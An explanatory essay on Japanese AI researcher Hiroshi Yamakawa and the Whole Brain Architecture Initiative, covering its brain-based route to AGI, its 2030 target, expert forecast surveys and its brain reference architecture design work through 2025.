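# Hiroshi Yamakawa's expectations for human-level AI and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's 2030 target

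## Yamakawa, the brain-based approach and the effect of deep learning, to 2015

Hiroshi Yamakawa (born 1965) is a Japanese AI researcher who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that he and other researchers set up in 2015. WBAI promotes building a machine with human-like general intelligence by writing a learning program for each major part of the brain, then connecting the programs roughly as those parts are connected in the brain. Its official goal is to build such a machine by around 2030. Yamakawa has also given his own dates, and his views on how to keep such machines safe have changed a lot over the years.

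Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. A chess program does not qualify, because its designers built it for one task. Yamakawa (2016), in *人工知能のホットトピック* ("Hot Topics in Artificial Intelligence"), added that AGI is more than a bundle of narrow systems, need not be able to do everything from the start, and does not learn from a blank slate. He left consciousness out of the definition because it is hard to test for.

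Human-level AGI would handle this variety of problems about as well as a person does, while superintelligence would far exceed human ability in almost every field. Yamakawa has not always distinguished between them. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Full Transcript* (2017), he said that one could also think of AGI as "a technological target of AI which exceeds human intelligence".

An organisation can sincerely work towards finishing something by 2030 while most of its members think a later date more likely, so outsiders can infer little from a target alone about what anyone expects. In a forecast, someone gives the date when they expect an event, ideally with a probability.

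### Yamakawa's career before 2013

Yamakawa came to AI from physics. As a student in the 1980s he encountered the AI of that period, in which programmers described the world in symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. He told the Future of Life Institute that he "could not accept" it. Neural networks, which learn from examples, appealed to him more, and in 1989 he switched to them for his doctorate. His interest in how people form their sense of values led him to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. He completed his thesis on the subject in 1992. Chris Watkins had introduced Q-learning, now a standard method in the field, at about the same time, but Yamakawa didn't learn of it until about two years later.

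Yamakawa joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992 and continued working with neural networks, including autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce data and in doing so learn a compact description of it. In *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"), his slides for a later lecture at Kobe University, he called the combination of reinforcement learning with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, his dream of the 1990s. He tried stacking his autoencoders in layers but could not join the pieces into one learning system, and in the 2000s he had no chance to do this kind of basic research. In 2015 the London company DeepMind published a program that made the combination work. It learned to play Atari video games from the screen image alone and beat human experts at some of them.

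From about 2007 Yamakawa also took part in a project with the Japanese research institute RIKEN on the intuition of professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. Professionals could still beat computers at the time. In his account, they grasped a position at a glance and considered only a few strong moves, while the programs searched widely. He linked the players' ability to generate those few moves to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The basal ganglia are also the standard example of the approach he later championed.

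### The whole brain architecture approach

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that between 2014 and 2015 WBAI's founders settled on defining their method as creating human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". In practice, engineers identify how major parts of the brain learn, build machine-learning modules that learn in the same way, and connect them in a pattern based on the brain's wiring.

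A reinforcement-learning module, for example, can stand in for the basal ganglia. Neuroscientists think the basal ganglia help an animal choose the action with the highest expected reward, even when the reward is delayed, and reinforcement learning does the same in software. Yuuji Ichisugi of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), who developed the idea with Yamakawa, listed such pairings in a 2014 seminar talk, *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The Cerebral Cortex and Deep Learning"). The table simplifies his list.

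| Part of the brain | Job | Learning module |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Finding patterns and forming concepts | Pattern-finding networks, with deep learning for the visual areas |
| Basal ganglia | Choosing actions | Reinforcement learning |
| Hippocampus | Memory by association | A network that recalls a whole memory from a fragment |
| Cerebellum | Smooth movement | Simple neural networks such as the perceptron |

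Ichisugi put question marks beside two further entries, the prefrontal cortex and the language areas. The least certain entries were therefore those for planning and speech, the abilities that distinguish human intelligence from that of other animals.

Ichisugi compared the plan to building a good aeroplane with hints from birds, and nobody in the group proposed copying the brain neuron by neuron. Yamakawa advised starting from the coarsest possible model and adding detail only where the work required it. He wanted to use the brain for a practical reason. Engineers can combine machine-learning modules in an enormous number of ways and have little guidance on which combination will produce general intelligence. They design ordinary software by dividing the desired function into parts, but general intelligence has no single function to divide. The brain is the one working example, and it is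 already divided into parts.

The "central hypothesis" in Yamakawa's slides is that the brain works by combining well-defined machine learners in a fixed way, and that engineers who imitate this combination can build a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. The second claim does not follow from the first. Even if the brain does work this way, the imitation could fail because a coarse model leaves out some detail that matters. WBAI's later design data, the brain reference architecture, is an attempt to specify how much detail engineers need.

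### Why deep learning made AGI look reachable

Imitating the brain was an old idea by 2013, and Yamakawa's optimism came from what deep learning had recently added to it. The 2016 article explains his reasoning most clearly. He divided mental skills into "adult" and "child" intelligence. Adult intelligence covers planning and logical thought, which develop from about school age. People can explain how they do these things, so from the 1950s onwards programmers could write the steps down as rules. Child intelligence covers what an infant learns without instruction, such as recognising a cup or reaching for it, and nobody can explain these skills well enough to program them. The result is Moravec's paradox, in which engineers could get a computer to do logic long before they could get it to see and handle objects as a toddler does.

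A machine has to learn a skill from examples if nobody can write the skill down, but for decades computers were too slow and data sets too small for this. Deep learning became practical once computers were faster and data sets larger. Yamakawa was fairly careful in describing what this had achieved, writing that machines could now draw useful inferences from data at a human level in any range of tasks that supplies enough data. But he also concluded that nearly all the basic parts of AGI were now available, though they still had to be joined, and that the adult and child lines of research had begun to merge from about 2015.

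Neural networks were hard to join with classical reasoning programs because they store what they learn as patterns spread over many numbers, while classical programs work on symbols, each with a fixed meaning. Yamakawa thought engineers could either link the learned patterns to symbols and reason with the symbols, or find ways to reason on the patterns directly, as the program Word2Vec already did when it solved word analogies by arithmetic. He thought the human brain probably combined both methods, but he knew of no research linking the direct method to the brain.

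He also explained why AGI would need reasoning and could not learn everything from data. The wider the range of tasks, the less data there is for each, and a machine that faces a new problem often has no time to collect more. It then has to combine what it already knows.

Deep learning also filled a gap in the brain-based plan. Engineers had previously had no useful model of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that carries out most human thought. It has nearly the same six-layered circuit throughout, yet its regions learn to do very different things. A second obstacle was that neuroscientists understood the behaviour of a few neurons and of the whole brain, but little in between. By 2016 researchers could record about a thousand neurons at once in animals and were mapping the wiring of whole brains.

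Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that deep learning could partly explain about half the functions of the neocortex, and he supposed "for argument's sake" that a third of the whole process was complete. But the share of parts finished is little guide to how long connecting them would take, and nobody had yet connected them. Yamakawa was more guarded in his Kobe slides, where a chart of mental abilities showed adult intelligence as much less complete than the two-part story suggests. He drew language understanding as a wall on the chart and said that machines were learning the narrow tasks that do not require it.

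### The seminars and the 2014 papers

In the summer of 2013 Yamakawa, still at Fujitsu, began to discuss with Ichisugi and with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo whether a brain-like AI had become feasible. He told Ono (2015), in an interview for the advertising company Dentsu titled *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* ("What Happens When AI Surpasses Humanity?"), that progress in deep learning and neuroscience had prompted these talks. The three held the first open seminar on whole brain architecture on 19 December 2013 and the second six weeks later, with speakers on the visual cortex and on the latest deep-learning methods. By October 2016 there had been sixteen seminars, each attended by about 200 people.

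The group published its views at the 2014 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, made the optimistic case that researchers already had models, though incomplete ones, of all the main brain organs that matter for intelligence, and now had to work out how the organs cooperate. Ichisugi dismissed the common belief that the brain must run on an undiscovered principle as a modern vitalism, after the old belief that living things contain a special life force, and pointed out that the successful models in computational neuroscience were all quite ordinary and easy for computers to run.

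Ichisugi thought the brain still outperformed computers because evolution had built knowledge of the world into it. Each of the cortex's fifty or so areas starts out prepared for its own kind of input, such as sights, sounds or movements, and engineers would have to discover what that preparation is. This makes the task look larger than the remark about ordinary models implies, and so do Ichisugi's own results. Ichisugi reported that a brain-inspired network still under development read handwritten digits correctly about 92 per cent of the time. One of the simplest methods available scored 88 per cent on the same test, and the best deep network of 2012, which engineers had tuned for performance, scored over 99.

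In *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) called deep learning's success at recognising patterns an important step towards AGI. But they also listed what was still missing, including a way to connect symbols to the real world, a command of language, and the ability to imagine situations that are not present.

Arakawa and colleagues were sceptical of predicted dates for AGI. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would soon be able to design machines cleverer than themselves, but they thought he had given no concrete method for achieving this. Experts surveyed between 2009 and 2011 expected AGI within the next few decades, but Arakawa and colleagues cited research showing that experts had been making the same prediction for decades. They wrote that anyone who wanted a prediction based on more than hope should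 list the mental functions that AGI needs and the existing methods for each, then look at the gaps.

They did not carry out that analysis in the paper, and they gave no date. Ichisugi came closest with a draft roadmap that runs from 2013 through 2020 and then marks the date for human-like intelligence with a question mark. So in 2014 the founders had reasons to think AGI was possible and an order in which to build it, but they had published no estimate of how long the work would take.

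### The Dwango laboratory and the founding of WBAI

The seminars soon attracted funding from Dwango, an internet company whose chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, came to the third one. Dwango ran a tournament between professional shogi players and computers, and Kawakami had seen the professionals find it harder each year to win. He offered Yamakawa the job of directing a new Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in October 2014 as a long-term investment that was not expected to make an early profit.

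WBAI, a non-profit, followed in 2015, with Yamakawa as chair and Matsuo as one of two vice-chairs. The laboratory would develop the technology, while WBAI would train people, build shared software and bring AI researchers together with neuroscientists. Yamakawa wanted a separate body because he thought AGI should belong to everyone and feared that private development would work against this. He also expected a common plan based on the brain to help many independent teams build parts that fit together. WBAI held its first hackathon in September 2015.

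The group was confident by then. In slides on AIST's website, Ichisugi wrote that a year and a half of seminars had left the impression that there was no major obstacle to imitating the whole brain's architecture, although the model of the cortex was still the biggest bottleneck.

AI advanced faster than Yamakawa and his colleagues had expected, even though they were among the few people in Japan working openly towards AGI in 2014. Looking back in 2017 on the opening of the laboratory, Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that "we anticipated that AI would progress but not as explosively as it has". But the advances he described in that interview, in recognising images and speech, came from deep learning on tasks with plenty of data. They improved individual components, and the work of combining components according to the brain's architecture had barely begun.

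## The 2030 target and Yamakawa's own forecasts, 2015 to 2019

Yamakawa's article of October 2016 includes a timeline that runs from the first computers to the completion of human-like AGI, which is dated only "20XX". In an interview on 5 April 2017, he told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, that WBAI had an official goal of achieving AGI by around 2030. WBAI's statement of vision, mission and values, which he included in the interview, does not give a year.

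### The dates in the 2017 interview

The Future of Life Institute's interviewers asked for the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, by 2040 and by 2100, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. Yamakawa answered with years instead of odds. Besides giving the official goal, he said that Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AGI by 2029 and that he was "inclined to agree with him". He recalled estimating 2023 in a survey that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran in about 2011 or 2012. He also said that the people involved in WBAI averaged their own estimates and "came up with 2030".

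The official goal probably came from this average. Yamakawa did not mention a work schedule ending in 2030 or a calculation of the staff and money needed to finish by then. Three years earlier, Arakawa and colleagues, including Yamakawa, had recommended basing predictions on a list of the mental functions AGI needs and the methods still missing. In the interview, Yamakawa did not mention WBAI doing this before it chose 2030.

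He gave another reason for the date. Since WBAI promotes the development of AGI, he said, it was not telling people that AGI would take 100 years, which would be "well past the average estimate". This is reasonable for an organisation that depends on volunteers, few of whom would join a project they could not live to see finished. But a date chosen partly to encourage people is weaker evidence of what the people who chose it expected.

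His own view in 2017 was probably a little more optimistic than the group's. He said that he personally saw a possibility of AGI coming soon, but that the average was 2030. This remark and his leaning towards 2029 are the closest he came to a personal forecast in the interview, and he gave no probability.

More people have probably read the shortened version, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), published eleven days after the full transcript. It shortens the question to the odds "in the next 10 years" and keeps the remark about AGI coming soon and the WBAI average, but omits the official goal, Kurzweil's date and the 2023 estimate. Its readers would take 2030 for a group's prediction and would not learn that it was also an organisation's target.

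Kurzweil predicted that AI would match one person by 2029 and the whole of humanity combined by about 2045. Japanese coverage often gave only the later date. Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015), for example, described 2045 as Kurzweil's date for computers surpassing human intelligence. WBAI's 2030 target is one year later than Kurzweil's date for human-level AGI, although it looks fifteen years more optimistic when compared with the 2045 figure. The closeness of the two human-level dates is weak confirmation, because Yamakawa called Kurzweil's prediction well known and WBAI's members may have had it in mind when they made their own estimates.

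### What the WBAI average can mean

Yamakawa did not say how many people gave estimates, how widely the estimates varied or how WBAI worded the question. The two groups in this table are invented, and each has an average estimate of 2030.

| Invented group | Five estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032 | 2030 | 2030 |
| B | 2020, 2022, 2025, 2033, 2050 | 2030 | 2025 |

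Groups A and B have the same mean forecast for when AGI will arrive, so an outsider who knows only the mean cannot tell them apart. Everyone in group A expects AGI within two years of 2030. Group B's forecasts all fall outside that range, and the earliest and latest are thirty years apart.

It also matters whether WBAI's average was a mean or a median. If a sixth person joined group A and answered 2117, a hundred years after the interview, the mean would rise to about 2044 but the median would hardly move. One or two sceptics could have pushed a mean well past 2030, so if WBAI used a mean, either there were no such sceptics or some very early estimates balanced theirs.

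Even if everyone in a group named the same year, the probability they attached to it would still be unknown. Someone who answers "2030" may mean the year by which AGI is as likely as not to exist. Another person may give the year by which they would be nearly certain it exists, and a third the earliest year that seems realistic. An average of these answers has no clear meaning.

The estimates also came from people who had chosen to work with an organisation that promotes AGI, who are likely to be more optimistic than AI researchers in general. Yamakawa himself told the Future of Life Institute that participants at its 2017 Asilomar conference had not reached a consensus on timing. As editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, he was planning a series in which specialists would discuss the singularity from a technical viewpoint, to spread calmer views of it in Japan.

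### The 2023 estimate and the Oxford surveys

At least two polls fit Yamakawa's description of the survey he answered. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports one of them, an informal poll at a Future of Humanity Institute conference on 16 January 2011, which 35 people answered anonymously on paper. According to the blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), the respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150.

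The second survey was larger. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. One group had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and Yamakawa had a paper in the proceedings of one of them. It is therefore plausible that he took part in the survey, but the paper does not prove that he attended the conference or answered the questionnaire.

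In both surveys, the researchers asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AGI. Yamakawa recalled only one of his answers, 2023, and its meaning depends on which probability it went with. If it was his 10 per cent date, it was close to the second survey's median of 2022, and he thought AGI would probably not arrive by then. If it was his 50 per cent date, it was 17 years earlier than the median in the second survey and 27 years earlier than in the first.

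In 2011 or 2012 the year 2023 was eleven or twelve years away, and in 2017 Kurzweil's 2029 was twelve years away. If Yamakawa meant the same thing by both dates, his expected wait had not shortened in five years, despite the arrival of deep learning. Arakawa and colleagues had pointed out that experts' predictions kept moving back as time passed. Two dates, one of them recalled from memory, are too few to show that Yamakawa's predictions followed this pattern.

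Müller and Bostrom's survey is also the best comparison for WBAI's average because it shows what other specialists thought a few years earlier. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI because they feared it would associate the survey with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The table gives the median years.

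| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

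The AGI researchers were closest to Yamakawa in outlook, and their 50 per cent date was ten years later than WBAI's average. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since WBAI's members may have had something easier in mind than doing most human jobs. Definitions can change these dates a lot. Müller and Bostrom cite an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, who put the 50 per cent date at 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and at 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

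A preference for brain-based methods does not seem to explain the gap, because Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave. WBAI's basic idea was popular among the respondents, about 42 per cent of whom thought that algorithms discovered by neuroscientists would be among the most useful approaches.

In the survey, the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents named years centuries away. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never".

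The answers may not represent the whole field. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to measure opinion, not to offer a well-founded prediction.

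### The 2019 lecture

Yamakawa restated WBAI's goal in a lecture at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences on 27 February 2019. In the published summary of the lecture, *The Future of AI*, he wrote that after 2030 the world "would be more likely to witness the birth" of AGI. A few lines later he wrote that WBAI was aiming to complete human-like AGI by 2030.

The two statements are compatible if the second is a target, since a group may set an ambitious goal to get the result sooner. They would contradict each other only if Yamakawa had also said that WBAI would probably succeed on time, which he did not say in the summary.

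But the first statement does limit how confident he could have been in the target. Human-like AGI is one kind of AGI, so it cannot be more likely to exist by a given date than AGI of any kind. If AGI of any kind was more likely to come after 2030 than before, the chance that WBAI or anyone else would complete human-like AGI by 2030 was below one half.

The English wording could also mean only that AGI becomes more likely after 2030, which would be true on almost any view and has no bearing on the target. The summary is also not good evidence that Yamakawa had become more pessimistic since 2017. If he had thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2029, moving that date by a year or two would be enough to explain the new wording. The target had become slightly firmer, from "around 2030" to "by 2030", though the translation may account for the difference.

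### How fast AI would improve after reaching the human level

Yamakawa disagreed with Kurzweil much more about what would follow human-level AGI. Kurzweil expected AI to take 16 years to go from matching one person to matching all of humanity. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the interval "might be a few days or a few months". He was predicting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then improve it faster.

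His argument began with computer shogi. One programmer or a small team usually built each program and improved it step by step, without any great breakthrough. By his account, the programs caught up with the top human players in 2014, and programs at that level needed only a few years to become superhuman. He gave two reasons to expect general AI to progress faster. Investors would invest far more once AI became versatile enough to be valuable across the economy. And a human-level AGI could do AI research, so its makers could run large numbers of AI researchers around the clock.

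The shogi example supports the claim that progress need not slow down at the human level, but not a timescale of days, since the programs took years. Shogi is also an unusually easy case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once whether it won, while an AI researcher may have to run a long experiment to find out whether an idea works. More investment helps, but it takes months or years to turn money into chips and buildings. Shortening the timescale from years to days therefore depends almost entirely on the AI researchers.

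If matching humanity means, very crudely, running as many human-level AIs as there were people in 2017, or about 7.5 billion, then getting there from one AI takes about 33 doublings. Over Kurzweil's 16 years, each doubling could take almost six months. Over three months, each would have to take less than three days. Each doubling also needs twice as much hardware and electricity, unless the AIs become more efficient at the same rate.

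Yamakawa conceded part of this, saying that 16 years seemed too long "without some kind of technological bottleneck", such as the massive amount of electricity that many AGIs might need. This exception is large, because AI researchers working day and night could improve software quickly but would still have to wait for someone to build power stations. His forecast of days or months is much more plausible if most of the gain comes from better programs than if it comes from running more copies.

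Few of the specialists in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected anything so fast. Müller and Bostrom asked them how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 10 per cent overall, 15 per cent among the AGI researchers and 5 per cent among the most-cited authors. The overall median for the same outcome within thirty years was 75 per cent. Surpassing every human in most professions is also less demanding than matching humanity as a whole, so Yamakawa's expectation looks even more unusual.

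In the 2015 Dentsu interview, Yamakawa told Ono that he expected the singularity to unfold over a period of several years to somewhat more than ten, although people usually think of it as the moment when AI begins to design better AI by itself. His reason was that people using AI would speed up research in stages before AI could do it alone. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only once it was over, and he wanted to avoid a "hard" one that hurt many people.

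Yamakawa's 2015 and 2017 forecasts are compatible if they cover different periods. The era he described in 2015 includes the years in which people and AI still work together, while the days or months he forecast in 2017 start only once human-level AGI exists, so a long approach could end in a very short final stage. Even so, his emphasis had changed, and a final stage of a few days would leave people little time to adjust. In the 2019 lecture he called an intelligence explosion "quite possible" but did not estimate how long it would take.

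An intelligence explosion would also affect the value of WBAI's target. In 2015 Yamakawa expected the first human-level AGI to resemble the human brain if his group's approach succeeded. But he added that once AI began to design its own successors, those successors would not necessarily resemble the brain.

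## The engineering plan and the rise of large language models, 2020 to 2026

Speaking to the Future of Life Institute in 2017, Yamakawa supposed for argument's sake that a third of the work of modelling and joining the brain's parts was complete. He said that by solving one problem after another, "we will eventually reach 100%".

The remark doesn't imply a completion date, because calculating one from a fraction requires a starting point and a rate of progress. If the work began with the seminars of 2013, the first third took about four years, and at the same pace the rest would have taken until about 2025. If it began in the late 1950s with the perceptron, one of the learning modules on the group's list, the first third took sixty years, and at the same pace the rest would last beyond 2130.

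WBAI could not control the pace of research by itself. In slides from October 2019, Arakawa (2019) explained that WBAI mostly promoted and supported research instead of conducting it. For example, it offered a $4,000 prize for the most biologically plausible entry in a contest for AI agents. Its main project by then was a shared design for others to build from.

### The brain reference architecture

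In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) noted that few researchers both know neuroscience thoroughly and can write software, and that no individual can absorb all the relevant findings. He therefore proposed that people with expertise in neuroscience would write standard design data, called the brain reference architecture, and programmers who knew little about the brain would build software from it.

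The design data has two parts. One is a map of the brain's circuits, which Yamakawa calls the brain information flow. The map is a network whose nodes are groups of neurons and whose arrows are the bundles of nerve fibres that carry signals between them. It covers only anatomy, so the same map can be used for any task.

The smallest unit on the map is a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of one type in one brain region. A receiving neuron can chemically identify the type of neuron that contacts it, but it doesn't distinguish between neurons in the same group, so a programmer can treat the group's output as a single variable. These units are much finer than those in the 2014 scheme, which matched one learning module to each large organ. By 2021 Yamakawa thought divisions such as "neocortex" or "hippocampus" were too coarse to guide the recreation of behaviour. He also ruled out modelling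 the chemistry inside neurons, which would complicate the design and take far more computing power.

The other part is the hypothetical component diagram. Programmers often draw component diagrams to show what each piece of a program computes and which other pieces it depends on. In Yamakawa's version, each component must match a circuit on the map, and each dependency must match a connection. He called the diagrams hypothetical because neuroscientists have worked out the operating principles of only a few brain regions. WBAI accepts different diagrams for the same circuit, even contradictory ones, if each is consistent with the evidence.

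### The basal ganglia example

Yamakawa illustrated the format with the basal ganglia and a type of reinforcement learning called actor-critic learning. One part of the program, the critic, estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation. Another part, the actor, chooses what to do. After each step the program calculates how far the result differed from the expectation:

error = reward received + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

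The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a rat at a junction expects future food worth 5 units. It turns left and finds no food yet, but enters a corridor that it has learned to value at 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The positive error means that turning left was better than expected, so the program becomes more likely to do it again, whereas a negative error would make it less likely.

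On the circuit map, one uniform circuit lies in the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, and another consists of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. In the component diagram, the striatal circuit becomes the component that calculates the value of actions, and the dopamine neurons become the component that calculates the error. The dopamine signal corresponds to the error. A programmer can write and connect both components without knowing how dopamine works in the brain.

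The example shows how the format works, but it is a poor test of whether the method can discover anything, because neuroscientists had linked dopamine to this error before Yamakawa drew the diagram. No such result exists for most of the brain.

### Working out what a circuit does

Neuroscientists usually identify a circuit's function by finding activity in it that tracks something outside the brain. "Place cells", for example, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. This works for clear signals and for regions close to the senses or muscles, but elsewhere the activity mixes many kinds of information and is hard to interpret. Anatomical data covers nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents, so Yamakawa proposed reasoning from anatomy, using a procedure he called the structure-constrained interface decomposition method.

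The designer first maps the wiring of a brain region and settles on its overall function. The designer then splits that function into smaller ones in as many ways as the wiring allows, producing a list of candidate diagrams. Finally, the designer rejects candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. Researchers first used the method to locate the part of the entorhinal cortex that tracks an animal's position by adding up its movements.

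Yamakawa acknowledged that taking a natural organ apart as if someone had designed it might not work. He answered that evolution selects for useful mechanisms, so the parts of a brain often do have a purpose. But it is easier to rule out a function from the wiring than to prove one. In its *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023, revised April 2024), the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative warned that a small, simple circuit fits too many possible functions, and advised designers to choose wider regions and keep several candidates. It also said there is "little guarantee" that a diagram matches the truth about the brain.

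### From separate modules to one system

Yamakawa planned to combine software built for different tasks into one AGI by merging modules. Suppose one team builds software for finding a route and another for recognising places, and both follow the circuit map. If each program has a component for the same hippocampal circuit, the teams know to merge those two components, which would be hard to identify without the map. They can keep the one that matches the brain better or design a new one with the strengths of both.

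Yamakawa also warned that machine-learning components often do not behave as designed, and that the problem grows quickly as engineers connect more of them. He recommended starting with simple components that follow fixed rules, then replacing them one at a time with components that learn.

Yamakawa set four milestones: a circuit map, component diagrams and integrated software, each covering almost the whole brain, and then a stage at which researchers could search for a working AGI by running and testing that software in a virtual world. In a September 2021 University of Tokyo press release, he described the first integrated software as an intermediate goal, after which most of the work would be merging and tuning modules from different projects. He gave no dates for the milestones in the paper, and he accepted that something might still be missing even when all the parts seemed to work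 together.

### Progress since 2021

WBAI and its collaborators produced several further plans. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) addressed how to reach a finished system in *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*. Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) tried to define when human-level AI has been reached in *人間レベルAIへの到達を定義するための包括的技術地図* ("A Comprehensive Technology Map for Defining the Attainment of Human-Level AI"). AGI research usually aims for one system that can do many tasks, but nobody can list all the tasks, so nobody can tell when the work is complete. Yamakawa and Matsuo instead proposed a checklist of the kinds of processing an AI needs to model the world. They matched it to the consultancy McKinsey's list of abilities used at work, and argued that building everything on the checklist should basically make human-level AI possible.

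This is close to the analysis that Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise recommended in 2014. It would make a target easier to test, but an AI could have every ability on the checklist without those abilities working together as one mind, or without resembling a brain.

Large language models have meanwhile become tools for building the brain data. In *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) argued that the literature is so large that covering the whole brain requires software to extract the circuits automatically. Yamakawa's team was already doing some of this under a public research grant, *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, which is worth about 74 million yen (roughly half a million US dollars) and runs until March 2027. According to the grant's annual report for fiscal year 2023, the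 latest in Japan's KAKEN grant database, the team had used language models to help enter data from about 250 papers and still planned to write software for several brain organs.

The table compares the 2021 milestones with what WBAI and its collaborators had reported by November 2025.

| Milestone | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| Circuit map of almost the whole brain | A first version exists, and researchers are still adding detail |
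| Component diagrams for almost the whole brain | Examples for individual regions and functions |
| Integrated software for almost the whole brain | Models of single regions, and an early prototype based on rough brain divisions |
| Search for a working AGI with that software | Requires the integrated software |

The first entry needs some qualification. WBAI announced in its design guide that it had created circuit data for the entire brain, but the data for the neocortex comes from humans and other apes, and the data for the regions beneath it comes mainly from rodents. Designers may add "makeshift" circuits where they lack anatomical evidence. WBAI has therefore covered the whole brain in outline, but it has not published what percentage is detailed enough to build from.

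The software covers much less. In *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, a talk at WBAI's third international workshop, Taniguchi (2025) described a model based on the hippocampus and nearby areas that helps a robot work out where it is. It did better than conventional models and recovered when someone moved the robot without warning. Taniguchi's group had also merged the design data for the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is involved in fear, but had yet to build the combined model. A robot using that model could take emotion into account when choosing a route. In *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022), Taniguchi, Yamakawa and two colleagues had designed a model for dividing speech into sounds and words.

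Turning a map into software can be awkward even for one region. Taniguchi's models cannot contain loops, but the brain has many, so designers have to split the connections between two models or redraw a loop as a link to the next moment in time.

In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (2025), Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues acknowledged that their approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". BITS is a framework for turning a design into a tested program. Developers can build each uniform circuit from simulated neurons that fire in spikes, which are more realistic, or from ordinary neural networks, which run faster. They then check how well the program does its task, whether its activity resembles brain recordings, how closely its structure follows the design, and whether damaging a part causes the faults seen in an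 injured brain. These tests are sensible, but eight years after Yamakawa's remark about a third of the process, his team was still working out how to build the large system that the plan requires.

### Whether WBAI still holds to 2030

In his 2019 lecture, Yamakawa still gave 2030 as the target for completing human-like AGI. He did not repeat the date in the 2021 paper's list of milestones. In 2024 he promised to publish the design data for such an AGI "as soon as possible", but did not promise to complete the AGI itself. Taniguchi's 2025 list of remaining work includes linking the robot models to the WBAI roadmap, but gives no year for doing so.

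None of these documents shows whether WBAI still aims for 2030, has moved the date or has quietly stopped using it. The lack of any mention is only weak evidence of a change, because researchers often leave an organisation's targets out of technical papers. If WBAI has set dates for its milestones, they are most likely to be in the 2023 technology roadmap. The only firm date in the later plans is March 2027, when the research grant ends. That grant is for studying how behaviour changes, so its end date is not a deadline for AGI.

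### From a route to AGI to a go-between

Yamakawa originally presented the brain as a faster way to reach AGI. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that his approach could produce the first AGI, and the subtitle of his 2021 paper is about accelerating AGI by referring to the brain. In that paper he noted that at least 72 AGI projects existed at the end of 2020 and mentioned OpenAI's "remarkable language model results".

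By 2024 Yamakawa was planning for someone else to reach human-level AI first. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human Brain-Like AI as a Bridge between Superintelligence and Humanity"), an article for a symposium at Niigata University of International and Information Studies, he expected AGI and superintelligence to appear in many forms and people to find it hard to control them (Yamakawa, 2024). He proposed "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligences recognise each other's dignity and adjust to each other. A human-like AGI could help because it would think like a person at close to the speed of a superintelligence.

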